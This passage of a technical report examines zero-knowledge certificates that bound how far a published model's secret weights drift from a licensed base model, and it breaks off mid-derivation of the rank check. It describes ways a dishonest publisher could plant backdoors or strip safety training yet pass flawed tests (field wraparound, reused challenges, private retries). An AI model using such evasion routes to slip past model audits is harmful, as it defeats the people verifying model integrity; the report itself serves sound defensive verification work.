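# Zero-knowledge proofs of norm, rank and sparsity bounds on neural network weights

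## What a weight certificate states, and who relies on it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A weight certificate is a zero-knowledge proof that some measure of a neural network's secret weights, or of their difference from the weights of a trusted model, stays under a stated limit. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together with the network's layout they determine what it computes. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Certified but Private* that most work combining zero-knowledge proofs with machine learning has instead aimed to prove that a secret model produced a given output, or that its developer trained it properly.

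Suppose a firm licenses a language model, trains it further on its own documents and sells access to the result. The licence permits only one kind of change, a low-rank adapter (LoRA) of rank 8. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product BA to the frozen matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An auditor must confirm that the firm kept to the licence. Anyone with both sets of weights could subtract one from the other and check the rank of the difference, but the firm will not hand over the new weights. It wants to keep them secret for commercial reasons, and Zhong and colleagues point out that exposed weights also help attackers and can leak information about the training data. The firm instead publishes a short string that commits it to the new weights without revealing them, along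 with a proof that each new matrix differs from the licensed one by a matrix of rank at most 8.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) named this problem in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*. The later revision of their April 2026 paper uses the same example, in which a publisher claims a rank-8 adapter, and the verifier requires a rank bound of 8 and rejects any change that exceeds it.

This gives the auditor slightly less than the licence requires, because a rank bound constrains the final weights but not how the firm produced them. Any difference of rank 8 or less satisfies the bound, whether the firm trained on its documents, trained on poisoned data or edited the weights by hand. The word "only" in the licence is also harder to verify than it seems, since a language model contains hundreds of matrices. If the certificate bounds only the matrices that carry adapters, the firm could retrain the rest completely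 and still pass. A policy (the set of bounds that the verifier demands) therefore has to cover every matrix, with a bound of zero for those the firm was not supposed to change.

### Measuring a change in weights

W0 denotes the weights of the base model, the trusted starting point, and W* denotes those of the published model. The drift is Δ = W* − W0. Shang and colleagues treat a network as a list of blocks, usually one per weight matrix, each with its own drift and bound. For example, a block of four weights might have rows (0.50, −0.20) and (0.10, 0.30) before fine-tuning and (0.53, −0.20) and (0.14, 0.35) after it. Its drift would then have rows (0.03, 0) and (0.04, 0.05).

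| Measure | Definition | Value for this drift |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | square root of the sum of the squared entries | √0.0050 ≈ 0.0707 |
| Spectral norm | largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector | √0.0045 ≈ 0.0671 |
| Maximum norm | largest entry, ignoring sign | 0.05 |
| Rank | smallest number of column-times-row products that sum to the matrix | 2 |
| Number of nonzeros | count of entries other than zero | 3 |

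The drift maps the vector (1, 1) to (0.03, 0.09), which is 0.0671 times as long. The spectral norm is 0.0671 because the drift scales no vector by a larger factor. If the entry 0.05 were zero, the rank would fall to 1, because the matrix would equal the column (0.03, 0.04) times the row (1, 0).

The maximum norm never exceeds the spectral norm, which never exceeds the Frobenius norm. The three hardly differ in a block this small, but they can differ widely in a large one. If every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 drift is 0.001 in size, the maximum norm is 0.001 and the Frobenius norm is 4.096, whatever the signs. The spectral norm is also 4.096 if all the signs agree, but about 0.13 if they are random. A policy that bounds "the norm" without naming one therefore leaves the permitted drift largely unspecified. Shang and colleagues use the Frobenius norm. Their three classes of permitted drift are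 those with Frobenius norm at most ε, with rank at most r, and with at most k nonzero entries (a sparsity bound). A policy can also impose several of these bounds on one block. The example Shang and colleagues give for a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, puts rank bounds on the attention matrices, norm bounds on the feedforward and normalisation layers, and a sparsity bound on the table of word embeddings.

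### Commitments and the statement to prove

The short string in the firm's case is a commitment. The firm computes C* = Com(W*; r*), where r* is a random number that it keeps to itself. Two properties make the string useful. It is hiding, so a verifier who studies C* learns nothing about W*, and it is binding, so the firm cannot later produce other weights that match the same C*. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, illustrate the need for binding with an insurer that uses a secret model to approve or deny claims. Without a commitment the insurer could pass an audit with one model and decide claims with another. (A commitment makes the swap detectable in principle; showing that the committed model is the one in use takes further proofs.)

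The commitment to the base model is C0 = Com(W0; r0). In the compliance relation of Shang and colleagues, the public statement consists of C0, C* and the class of permitted drift F, and the witness (the private part) consists of W0 and W*. The statement holds when C0 is a commitment to W0, C* is a commitment to W*, and W* − W0 lies in F. The witness also has to include r0 and r*, as it does in the corresponding relation of Luck and colleagues, because nobody can show that weights match a commitment without the random number used to make it. The provider of the base model must therefore give the firm r0 along with the weights.

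A proof system for this relation needs four properties, including completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a publisher who follows the protocol, and whose drift obeys the policy, can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a publisher whose drift breaks the policy has only a negligible chance of producing such a proof. Soundness holds however the publisher departs from the protocol, but only if its computing power is feasible, because a publisher with unlimited power could break the underlying cryptography.

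Luck and colleagues require knowledge soundness, which is stronger than plain soundness because the prover must possess a valid witness if the verifier accepts. Weight certificates need this stronger property because some commitment schemes are perfectly hiding. Under such a scheme, for any string C* and any weights, there exists some r* that makes them match. C* is then trivially a commitment to compliant weights, since it is a commitment to all weights, and a proof of that would be worthless. The verifier needs to know that the publisher holds compliant weights that open C*, and binding then rules out that it also holds others. In the revision, Shang and colleagues define soundness over pairs (W0, W*) as though the commitments determined the pair, so the definition works only if one reads knowledge soundness into it.

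A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers define this precisely with a simulator, an efficient algorithm that receives the public statement but not the weights and must produce a fake proof that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. The simulator can do this because, unlike a real prover, it can choose the random challenges itself. If a simulator exists, the verifier could have generated everything it saw without the firm's help, so the proof reveals nothing more about the weights. Any information the simulator needs as input counts as disclosed.

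Succinctness requires proofs to stay short and quick to check as models grow. In the revision, proof size and checking time may grow only with the security level, the policy's structural parameter (ε, r or k) and the logarithm of the number of weights.

### Integers, random challenges and hashes

Proof systems of this kind work in a finite field rather than on real numbers. Here, that means the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1 with arithmetic modulo a large prime q. The prover encodes each weight in fixed point by multiplying it by a public scale and rounding. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025), a system for proving that a secret image classifier computed its output correctly, uses a scale of 2^12, or 4,096. At that scale, the weight 0.10 in the small example becomes 410 and 0.14 becomes 573. The encoded drift is therefore 163, although encoding 0.04 directly would give 164. A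 negative number such as −819 becomes q − 819.

The certificate then holds for the integers, but only approximately for the model that the firm trained. Zhong and colleagues list this as a limitation of PANDA, their system for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a secret model's answer. The gap is usually small. In the experiments of Maheri and colleagues, an unpruned ResNet-20 classified 68.7% of test images correctly in ordinary arithmetic and 67.9% in its encoded form. Encoding can distort drift more than accuracy, however, because fine-tuning can move individual weights by tiny amounts. At a scale of 4,096, a change of 0.00001 to a weight leaves its integer unchanged about 96% of the time. A scale that works well for proving outputs could erase much of the drift that a certificate is supposed to measure, so the verifier has to fix the scale as part of the policy.

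Numbers in a finite field also have no inherent size. Modulo 101, for example, a drift with entries 10 and 1 would appear to have length zero, because the squares of its entries sum to 101, which equals zero. Real systems use far larger primes (Shang and colleagues use a 256-bit prime in their rank example), but a dishonest publisher may deliberately choose entries large enough to cause wraparound. Norm certificates therefore rely on range proofs, which show that a committed number lies in a stated interval. Zhong and colleagues build theirs from a public table of all permitted values and a proof that each secret number appears in it.

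Random challenges make short proofs about millions of numbers possible. Suppose a publisher has committed to two long lists and claims that they are equal. The verifier picks a random field element as the coefficient for each position, and the publisher proves that the two lists have the same weighted sum. If the lists differ anywhere, the sums agree with probability only 1/q, where q is the size of the field. The publisher must commit to the lists before the verifier picks the coefficients. If it knew in advance that the coefficients for two positions would be 2 and 3, it could change the entries there by 3 and −2 without changing the sum.

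A live exchange is awkward for a certificate that many people may want to check over several years. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the exchange by having the publisher generate the challenge instead of the verifier. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of everything it has sent so far, including the commitments, and uses the result as the challenge. It cannot adapt the commitments to the challenge, because changing them changes the hash, and anyone can recompute the hash later. Shang and colleagues use the method with labelled transcripts, in which each kind of sub-proof hashes under its own label, so that a challenge from one cannot be used in another. The security argument treats the hash as a truly random function. However, a publisher can privately discard an unlucky challenge, change a random number in a commitment and hash again, as often as it likes. If a false proof would survive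 one challenge in a billion, a cheating publisher could get it through by trying a few billion times, though it would have no realistic chance against a live verifier. The error per attempt therefore has to be far smaller than in a live exchange.

### The parties and what each takes on trust

The threat model in the revised paper by Shang and colleagues has three parties. A provider releases the base model and publishes C0. A publisher (they call it the fine-tuner) makes W* and publishes C* with a proof. A verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor, a platform or a customer, receives the two commitments, the policy and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

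The assumption that the provider is trusted is important because a certificate measures only distance from W0, not the quality of W0 itself. If the base model already contains a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off), a publisher who changes nothing gets a perfect certificate for a model with that backdoor. All parties must also agree on which model C0 stands for.

The publisher is not trusted. It has full access to W0, may change any weight by any means, and may construct its proof after inspecting the finished model. Luck and colleagues grant their malicious model provider the same freedom over weights and training data. Unlike this report, they assume an auditor who follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the exchange. They make this assumption for convenience, and add that suitable non-interactive proofs also protect the weights against a fully dishonest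 auditor. The same applies to certificates that use the Fiat–Shamir method, since the verifier then sends no messages with which it could probe.

The verifier is assumed to set the policy, following a contract or a regulation. If the publisher chose the policy instead, it could offer a rank bound of 4,096 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which every matrix of that size satisfies. The resulting certificate would be sound and succinct but would give the verifier no information about the weights.

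The threat model assumes that commitments are hiding and binding, and it does not rely on trusted hardware. The prototype also assumes that a secret number has been destroyed. Its rank proofs use KZG commitments, whose public parameters are generated from that number, and anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this and name alternatives that need no such setup but have larger proofs and slower checking. Their threat model excludes faulty random numbers, timing leaks and badly chosen policies.

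The construction is motivated by publishers who plant backdoors or strip out a model's safety training, and both are listed among the representative attacks. In the formal definition, though, the adversary wins only by getting the verifier to accept a drift that violates the policy. If the policy allows rank-8 changes, a sound proof system will certify a backdoor that fits inside one. The revision includes a disclaimer that the certificate enforces the declared structure, does not guarantee that the model is correct or benign, and leaves safety evaluation as a separate task. Proofs about what a model does, such as PANDA's proofs of robustness, are behavioural certificates. A weight certificate can substitute for one only with an argument that links the size or shape of the drift to the behaviour.

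### Bounds on drift and bounds on the weights themselves

The compliance relation concerns the difference between two models. A certificate can also state an absolute bound on W* alone, for instance that no matrix has a spectral norm above 2, or that at least half of the weights are zero. Such a statement does not involve a base model, so it needs no trusted provider and suits a model that a firm has trained from scratch. The formal relation changes only slightly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about the training of language models, uses one relation for both cases. The witness contains the released weights, and also a reference checkpoint when the statement compares two states of a model.

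An absolute bound limits the published weights W*, while a drift bound limits W* − W0, their difference from the base model's weights. Suppose W* is −W0, the base model with every sign reversed. It has the same norms, rank and number of nonzeros as the base model, so it passes any absolute bound that the base model passes. But its drift is −2W0, whose norm is twice that of the base model. Conversely, a model whose drift has only three nonzero entries may or may not be sparse.

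A verifier who knows the norm, rank or number of nonzeros of the base model W0 can convert a drift certificate for that quantity into an absolute bound. The norm of W* is at most the norm of W0 plus the norm of the drift, and the same inequality holds for rank and for the number of nonzeros. For rank and sparsity, the resulting bound is usually too loose to be useful, because base models tend to have nearly full rank and few zeros. From an absolute certificate, a verifier can infer only a crude bound on drift, since two matrices of norm at most c lie within 2c of each other.

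### What the verifier learns anyway

Zero knowledge hides everything except the statement being proved, which can itself reveal information, starting with the architecture. A policy that assigns a bound to each block reveals the number of blocks, and the commitments and proofs usually assume that the blocks' dimensions are known. Zhong and colleagues, Maheri and colleagues and *zkLLMPoT* all make the architecture public and hide only the weights. Zhong and colleagues suggest padding a network with dummy layers and weights to hide its exact dimensions.

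A policy with bounds tight enough to be useful also largely describes how the publisher fine-tuned the model. Shang and colleagues advise setting the rank bound at or slightly above the adapter's rank. For prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial input tokens, they advise setting the sparsity bound k to the number of those tokens times the embedding length. With embeddings of length 4,096, a published k of 81,920 reveals a prefix of 20 tokens.

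A true bound also narrows down the weights for anyone who holds the base model. If the Frobenius norm of the drift is at most ε, every weight of the secret model lies within ε of the corresponding base weight. If a 4,096 by 4,096 drift has rank at most 8, then 65,472 free parameters describe it instead of 16.8 million. These disclosures don't breach zero knowledge, and neither does a series of certificates, each of which reveals one fact. But if a publisher will say whether the norm of its drift is below any threshold a verifier names, the verifier can locate the norm to about one part in a million with twenty questions.

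Other leaks come from how a system constructs its proofs. In the obvious design for PANDA, the prover would declare which of several cases applied at points along each neuron's activation curve. Zhong and colleagues saw that these declarations would leak information derived from the private weights, so they replaced the cases with conditions that apply uniformly. For simplicity, their prototype still uses variants of its components that are not zero-knowledge. They estimate that the zero-knowledge variants would increase proving time by a small constant factor.

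*TeleSparse* leaks information about a network's sparsity, the share of its weights that are zero. To make proofs faster, Maheri and colleagues prune the network, setting its least important weights to zero, and omit the arithmetic involving those zeros from the proof. The proof then has fewer constraints, which shrinks the verification key, the public data against which a verifier checks proofs. A verifier can estimate the sparsity ratio by comparing the key's size with that for the unpruned architecture. The privacy theorem allows for this leak, since its simulator receives the ratio as an input. The weights' values and positions stay hidden, and Maheri and colleagues think it highly unlikely that revealing the ratio does any harm. They propose adding dummy constraints to obscure the count, though proving and checking take longer as more are added, and they leave open how many would suffice.

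If a certificate bounds the number of changed weights by k, a leak of this sort would reveal something close to the exact number. The prototype by Shang and colleagues contains a possible source of such a leak. Before committing to the list that marks which weights have changed, it compresses the list by run-length encoding, which stores each stretch of identical entries as a single count. The compressed length depends on how many weights changed and how they cluster. Unless the publisher pads the compressed list to a fixed size, anything in the proof that varies with its length carries information that the simulator does not have.

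## Proving a bound on a norm

To certify a norm bound, a publisher must prove that the squared entries of its drift sum to at most ε², without revealing the entries or the sum. It can do this exactly, with a proof that covers every entry, or statistically, by measuring the drift along a few random directions and proving that the measurements are small. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* uses the statistical method in both its April version (Shang and Chen, 2026) and its revision (Shang and colleagues), but the soundness argument fails in both. A small change repairs the test, though a certificate then needs far more measurements than the prototype takes.

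### Norm proofs in federated learning

Cryptographers developed most of the known methods for proving a norm bound for use in federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each of them trains the model on its own data and returns an update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server combines the updates to adjust the shared model. Since an update can expose the data behind it, clients often hide their updates with secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum.

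Hidden updates also give cover to a cheat. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, showed that one client can plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling its update up by a factor of 30 or 100, so that it overpowers everyone else's. A server that could see the updates would throw out the oversized one. In RoFL each client instead attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the norm of its hidden update is below a limit. (How many harmful updates such a limit stops is a question for experiments.)

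An update, like a drift, is the difference between two lists of weights, so a publisher can use the same proofs. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) and most other such systems use Pedersen commitments. A Pedersen commitment to a list of numbers v₁, …, v_L is the product G₁^v₁ ⋯ G_L^v_L · H^r, where r is random and the G's and H are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly compute logarithms. Dividing one such commitment by another gives a commitment to the difference of the two lists, so a verifier who holds C* and C0 can compute a commitment to the drift without the publisher's help.

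A federated server takes part live in every round, whereas people who were never in contact with the publisher must be able to check a certificate. The server also has to add up the commitments of many clients. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, rule out zkSNARKs, a family of very short, general-purpose proofs, because they do not combine by addition. A publisher has no commitments to add up, so it can use zkSNARKs.

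### The exact proof

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the entries of the drift after fixed-point encoding and B the encoded bound, all integers. The publisher must prove that B² − (x₁² + … + xₙ²) is nonnegative. It can do this by committing to this difference and attaching a range proof. RoFL uses Bulletproofs range proofs, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of ranges. According to Zhu and colleagues, a RoFL client also proves a range for every entry, so its work grows with the number of entries times the number of bits in each.

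Ma and colleagues describe an alternative that does not depend on the number of bits. Lagrange proved in the eighteenth century that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. No negative number is. So the publisher finds four numbers a₁, …, a₄ such that

B² = x₁² + … + xₙ² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

and proves that this equation holds. A fast algorithm finds the four numbers, and they stay secret along with the drift.

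For example, a block of four weights might have drift entries of 0.03, 0, 0.04 and 0.05. Scaled by 100, these become 3, 0, 4 and 5, and their squares sum to 50. If B is 8, the publisher has to write the difference, 64 − 50 = 14, as a sum of four squares, and 3² + 2² + 1² + 0² works. If B is 7, the difference is 49 − 50 = −1, which can't be written as a sum of squares because it is negative.

No four integers have squares that sum to −1, but the proof system checks the equation only modulo q. Modulo 101, −1 is the same as 100, which is 10². A publisher who declares 10, 0, 0 and 0 therefore satisfies the equation, because 50 + 100 = 150 and 150 − 101 = 49. The verifier then accepts a proof that a drift of norm 7.07 has norm at most 7. In a field of the size used in practice, the same trick would hide a drift of any size.

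The publisher therefore has to show first that all n + 4 numbers are small. If each is below √(q/(2n + 8)), their squares sum to less than q/2 and cannot wrap around. If B² is also below q/2, the equation holds over the integers whenever it holds modulo q. In the example, n is 4 and q is 1,009, so the limit is about 7.9. The honest publisher's numbers are all below this limit. A cheating publisher with B = 7 would need four squares that sum to 1,008 or more, but the squares of four numbers no larger than 7 sum to at most 196.

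To show that the entries are small, Ma and colleagues use an approximate proof instead of a range proof on each of several million entries, which would take more work than the norm proof it supports. A prover can always complete the approximate proof if every entry is below some limit, but has only a negligible chance of doing so if any entry is more than γ times that limit. If the largest entry falls between these bounds, the proof may or may not succeed. This gap is harmless because the entries are normally far below the size at which wraparound becomes possible. With a 256-bit prime and a 4,096 by 4,096 block, the wraparound limit is about 2^115, while the entries of a drift encoded at a scale of 2^24 will normally be below 2^30. The approximate proof requires one linear proof (a proof that a committed list has a stated weighted sum, for public weights) on a list only 128 places longer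 than the original.

The prover must still show that the list v = (x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, a₄) has an inner product of B² with itself. Ma and colleagues use the inner-product argument from Bulletproofs for this. That argument alone is not zero-knowledge, so the prover masks v with two random lists, d and d′. It commits to both lists, and to the numbers t₁ = v·d′ + d·v and t₂ = d·d′, before it learns a random challenge χ. It then runs the argument on v + χd and v + χd′, which look like random lists to anyone else and whose inner product must equal B² + χt₁ + χ²t₂. If v·v were not B², the inner product and this expression would be different quadratics in χ and could agree for at most two of the q possible challenges. A further check establishes that both masked lists contain the same v.

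The verifier obtains its commitment to v by multiplying the commitment to x₁, …, xₙ by a separate commitment to a₁, …, a₄, which a cheating publisher could exploit. If one entry of the drift is 100, the publisher could put −97 in that entry's position in the separate commitment, and the product would look like a commitment to an entry of 3. Ma and colleagues prevent this by raising each commitment to its own random power and dividing the matching public weights by the same number, so that the −97 no longer reduces the 100 to 3. The prover learns the powers only after publishing all the commitments.

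Proving a bound on the maximum norm works similarly, but each entry x needs its own equation because B² − x² must be non-negative for every entry. A random weighted sum combines these equations into one, but it doesn't reduce the number of auxiliary numbers. With four per entry, the list becomes five times as long as the drift. Ma and colleagues need only three per entry, because 4(B² − x²) + 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and Legendre's theorem implies that any such positive number is a sum of three squares. For x = 5 and B = 8, the number is 157, or 12² + 3² + 2². If x exceeds B, the number is negative and the equation has no solution.

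Fixed-point encoding still introduces error, since rounding can change each entry of the drift by a whole unit. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block at a scale of 4,096, errors of that size in every entry would shift the Frobenius norm by 1.0, which may well be more than the policy allows in total. At a scale of 2^24, the worst case is 0.00024. The publisher can use the larger scale because the work required by the four-square method does not depend on the size of the numbers.

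A certificate built from Bulletproofs would be short but not succinct, because the verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of weights. That is tolerable for a federated server checking updates to a modest model, but the publisher of a language model with billions of weights would want to prove the same equation in a proof system with faster verification.

### The projection test

Shang and colleagues avoid squaring the drift at all. Their test for one block goes as follows:

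1. The publisher commits to W0 and W*.
2. The parties obtain m random vectors r₁, …, r_m. Each contains +1 or −1 for every weight in the block.
3. For each vector, the publisher adds up the entries of the drift with those signs, which gives a number z_i, and commits to it.
4. It proves that z_i really is the signed sum of W* minus the signed sum of W0.
5. It gives a range proof that |z_i| is at most τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where δ is the error the parties will tolerate.

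The verifier accepts if all 2m proofs are valid.

The square of a randomly signed sum equals the squared norm on average, because the positive and negative cross terms cancel. For the drift (3, 0, 4, 5), the sum is 12, 2, 4 or 6 in size, depending on the signs. The squares are 144, 4, 16 and 36, and their average is 50, which is the squared norm. Any single measurement may be far off, so the test has to allow for that. The measurements stay inside commitments because each one would give the verifier a linear equation in the secret weights.

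The threshold τ comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For random signs, the chance that |z_i| exceeds t is at most 2 exp(−t²/(2‖Δ‖²)), where ‖Δ‖ is the Frobenius norm. If the drift obeys the policy, each of the m measurements exceeds τ with probability at most δ/m, so the chance that any of them does is at most δ. A compliant publisher therefore passes with probability at least 1 − δ. This half of the analysis is correct, although the paper's general definition of fine-tuning integrity requires a compliant publisher to pass every time.

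The first two steps must happen in that order, because a publisher who knows the random vectors in advance can fit the drift to them. In the April version, Shang and Chen list the vectors among the public parameters, which exist before the publisher commits to anything. With 40 vectors, each weight has a pattern of 40 signs, one of about 1.1 trillion possible patterns. A 4,096 by 4,096 block contains about 141 trillion pairs of weights, so on average about 128 pairs share a pattern. The publisher could raise one weight of such a pair by a million and lower the other by a million, and all 40 measurements would still be zero. In the revision's appendix, the challenges come from a transcript that includes the commitments, which prevents this attack provided the random vectors are among those challenges.

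The claim that verification is independent of the block's size is also questionable. Shang and Chen argue that no step runs through the matrix entries, but the verifier begins by reconstructing random vectors that each have as many entries as the block. For 40 vectors and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the verifier has to reconstruct 671 million signs.

### Where the soundness proof goes wrong

Soundness requires that a drift well above ε fail the test. Theorem 1 of the revision states that if the verifier accepts, the Frobenius norm is at most (1 + γ)ε, except with probability δ, where 1 + γ = √(ln(2m/δ)/ln(1/δ)). The revision uses m = 40 and δ = 0.005, which give 1 + γ ≈ 1.35 and τ ≈ 4.40ε.

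Suppose the publisher changes only one weight, by 4.3ε. The Frobenius norm of this drift is 4.3ε, more than three times what the theorem permits. Because only one entry of the drift is nonzero, every signed sum is either +4.3ε or −4.3ε. Both are within the threshold, so the publisher always passes. Taking more measurements does not help, because they would all have the same magnitude and a larger m raises τ.

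A drift spread over many weights sometimes fails the test, but it passes far more often than the theorem allows. Its signed sums follow a nearly normal distribution whose standard deviation is the Frobenius norm. When that norm is 1.35ε, each sum has about a 0.1% chance of exceeding 4.40ε, so the publisher passes all 40 checks about 96% of the time. The test catches such a drift with 99.5% probability only when the norm reaches about 2.9ε.

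The error is in the first step of the appendix. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the chance of a large measurement, but a soundness proof needs an upper bound on the chance of a small measurement when the drift is large. Shang and colleagues wrongly apply Hoeffding's formula to this second chance, P(|z_i| ≤ τ). For a drift of zero, the formula would give no chance of passing, although a zero drift always passes. They then replace the norm in the formula with the smaller value (1 + γ)ε, which lowers an expression that they need to bound from above. They conclude that each measurement catches a violation with probability at least 99%, but the true probability may be 0.1%, or zero in the one-weight case. The shorter proof in the April version misuses the inequality in the same way.

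Demanding more certainty by lowering δ weakens the test further. At δ = 2^−128, a usual target in cryptography, the theorem's limit tightens to 1.02ε, but the threshold τ rises to 13.6ε, and a change of that size to one weight always passes. A smaller δ makes compliant publishers less likely to fail by chance, but it does so by raising the threshold, which lets more violations through. This arithmetic also conflicts with the April version, in which Shang and Chen report that the test rejects any drift more than ten percent over the bound, with an error below 2^−30. At δ = 2^−30, the threshold is at least 6.5ε for any number of measurements.

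A separate problem is that the number of measurements depends on the units of the weights. The revision sets m to 4 ln(1/δ)/ε², rounded up, where the bound ε is a length in those units. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.005, the formula gives 8,478 measurements. If the parties multiply all the weights by 4,096, as a fixed-point encoding does, the same bound becomes 204.8 and the formula gives one measurement, even though the drift itself has not changed. The formula probably comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, on which the test is modelled. The lemma has an expression of the same form, but its denominator contains the relative error of the measurement, which has no units.

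The April version contains one more mistake, which the revision corrects. In that version, Shang and Chen try to bound the spectral norm. They argue that, because the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, Hoeffding's inequality still holds with the spectral norm in its place. But the norm is in the denominator of a negative exponent, so substituting a smaller number gives a stronger statement than the one Hoeffding proved. As a result, compliant publishers can fail the test. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 drift with ε along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of ε, so it obeys the policy, but its Frobenius norm is 64ε. Each signed sum has about a 6% chance of staying within 4.40ε, and the chance that all 40 do is almost zero. These measurements depend on the sum of the squared entries and carry no direct information about the spectral norm. A Frobenius certificate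 does imply a spectral bound of the same size, but that bound is often very loose.

### Adding up the squares

Two changes repair the test. The random vectors have normally distributed entries instead of random signs, and the publisher proves a limit on z₁² + … + z_m² instead of on each z_i.

With normal entries, each z_i follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the Frobenius norm, however the drift is spread over the weights, so concentrating it in a single large entry gives no advantage. The sum of the squares, divided by the squared norm, follows the chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, and statisticians have tabulated both of its tails. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (Talwar, 2022) quotes general bounds for both. The appendix is missing the lower-tail bound, which limits the chance that the sum comes out far too small.

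A chi-square variable with 40 degrees of freedom is below 66.77 in 99.5% of cases and below 20.71 in only 0.5%. If the verifier accepts when the sum of squares is at most 66.77ε², a compliant publisher fails at most 0.5% of the time. A drift of norm cε passes only if the chi-square variable is below 66.77/c², which happens about 0.5% of the time for c = 1.8. So 40 measurements can distinguish a drift of norm ε from one of about 1.8ε, with a 0.5% error rate on each side. The one-weight drift of 4.3ε, which the original test always accepts, now has about one chance in 10^14 of passing.

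Both changes contribute. If the publisher used normal vectors but still proved a limit on each z_i separately, even the best threshold would separate ε only from about 2.5ε, because separate limits depend only on the largest of the 40 measurements.

The repaired guarantee has a gap between ε and 1.8ε. The publisher almost always passes below ε and almost always fails above 1.8ε, but in between the outcome depends on chance. Talwar includes such a gap in the definitions for his federated learning protocol, which must accept vectors of norm at most 1 and reject those of norm above some ρ greater than 1, with a stated error probability for each requirement. (In his setting the servers do see the measurements, so they add random noise to them to protect the client.) A policy enforced by a projection test should likewise state both the norm that the publisher may use and the norm that the certificate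 rules out.

### RiseFL and its pass rate

Zhu and colleagues had already built a sum-of-squares test into their federated learning system, RiseFL. A client first commits to its update. The server then announces a random number, and both sides hash it together with all the clients' public keys to get a seed for the random vectors. Because the client commits before it sees the vectors, it cannot fit its update to them. The hashing prevents the server from picking vectors that suit it, such as a 1 followed by zeros, which would test only the first entry of the update.

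The client commits to each measurement and proves that it matches the committed update. It then gives a range proof for each measurement, so that squaring it cannot cause wraparound. Next, it commits to the squares and proves that they are correct. A final range proof covers the difference between the permitted and actual sums of the squares. Range proofs apply to the k measurements instead of to all the weights, which is the main reason RiseFL clients need less computation than RoFL clients.

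Zhu and colleagues describe the test's accuracy with a pass-rate function F, where F(c) is an upper bound on the probability that an update with norm cB passes and B is the permitted norm. Apart from a small correction for rounding, F(c) is the probability that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom is below T/c². They choose T so that a compliant client fails with probability 2^−128, the same order as the chance that someone breaks the encryption. With k = 1,000, an update of norm 1.2B will very probably pass and one of norm 1.4B will very probably fail.

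They also calculate how much a client can gain by cheating. An oversized update does more damage if it passes and none if it fails, so the expected damage is proportional to c·F(c). For 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000 measurements, the maximum expected damage is 1.24, 1.13 and 1.08 times the damage possible under an exact check. Expected damage is a sensible way to judge the test in federated learning, because the server picks its random number after the client has committed. The client gets one attempt per round, and the server discards its update if it fails.

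### Retries

A publisher that uses the Fiat–Shamir method can retry in private. If its drift is 1.8ε and the repaired test has an error of 0.5%, it needs 200 attempts on average. Each takes little more than a new hash and 40 new measurements, and the publisher doesn't have to construct a proof until it finds vectors that let it pass. RiseFL's margin would not prevent this either. At 1.4B, F is about one in a thousand, which is small for a client with one attempt, but a publisher can easily make thousands.

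The chance that a violation passes must therefore be around 2^−128 per attempt. A compliant publisher's chance of failing can stay at 0.5%, since it may also try again. The chi-square distribution then gives the following trade-off.

| Measurements | Compliant publisher fails | Violation passes, per attempt | Drift that the test rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8ε |
| 40 | 0.5% | 2^−128 | 18ε |
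| 1,000 | 2^−128 | 2^−128 | 1.8ε |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 2^−128 | 1.5ε |
| 14,000 | 0.5% | 2^−128 | 1.1ε |

With 40 measurements, a non-interactive certificate for the bound ε only establishes a bound of 18ε. The parties could set ε to an eighteenth of the drift they want to exclude, but then many legitimate models would fail. Reducing the margin to ten percent takes about 14,000 measurements, which means some 235 billion multiplications for a single 4,096 by 4,096 block, along with 14,000 proofs that the measurements match the commitments. The four-square proof's only margin comes from rounding the weights, and it needs one inner product over the same block, plus the linear proofs that support it.

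## Proving a bound on rank or on the number of changed weights

The projection test accepts many drifts that only slightly exceed the norm limit, but checks for rank and sparsity reject even slight violations. Under a rank-8 policy, a drift of rank 9 fails as surely as one of rank 4,000, because the verifier checks an exact equation in a finite field. This exactness can also make an honest publisher fail, because rounding alone can raise the rank of a drift from 8 into the thousands.

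### Checking rank at a random point

A matrix has rank at most r exactly when it is a sum of r column-times-row products. Shang and colleagues express this in terms of polynomials. They turn a matrix W into a polynomial in two variables by using the entry in row i and column j, both counted from zero, as the coefficient of X^i Y^j:

P_W(X, Y) = Σ W_ij X^i Y^j

A column then becomes a polynomial f(X), a row becomes a polynomial g(Y), and their product becomes f(X)g(Y). So the drift has rank at most r exactly when there are r pairs of polynomials for which

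P_W*(X, Y) − P_W0(X, Y) = f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + f_r(X)g_r(Y)

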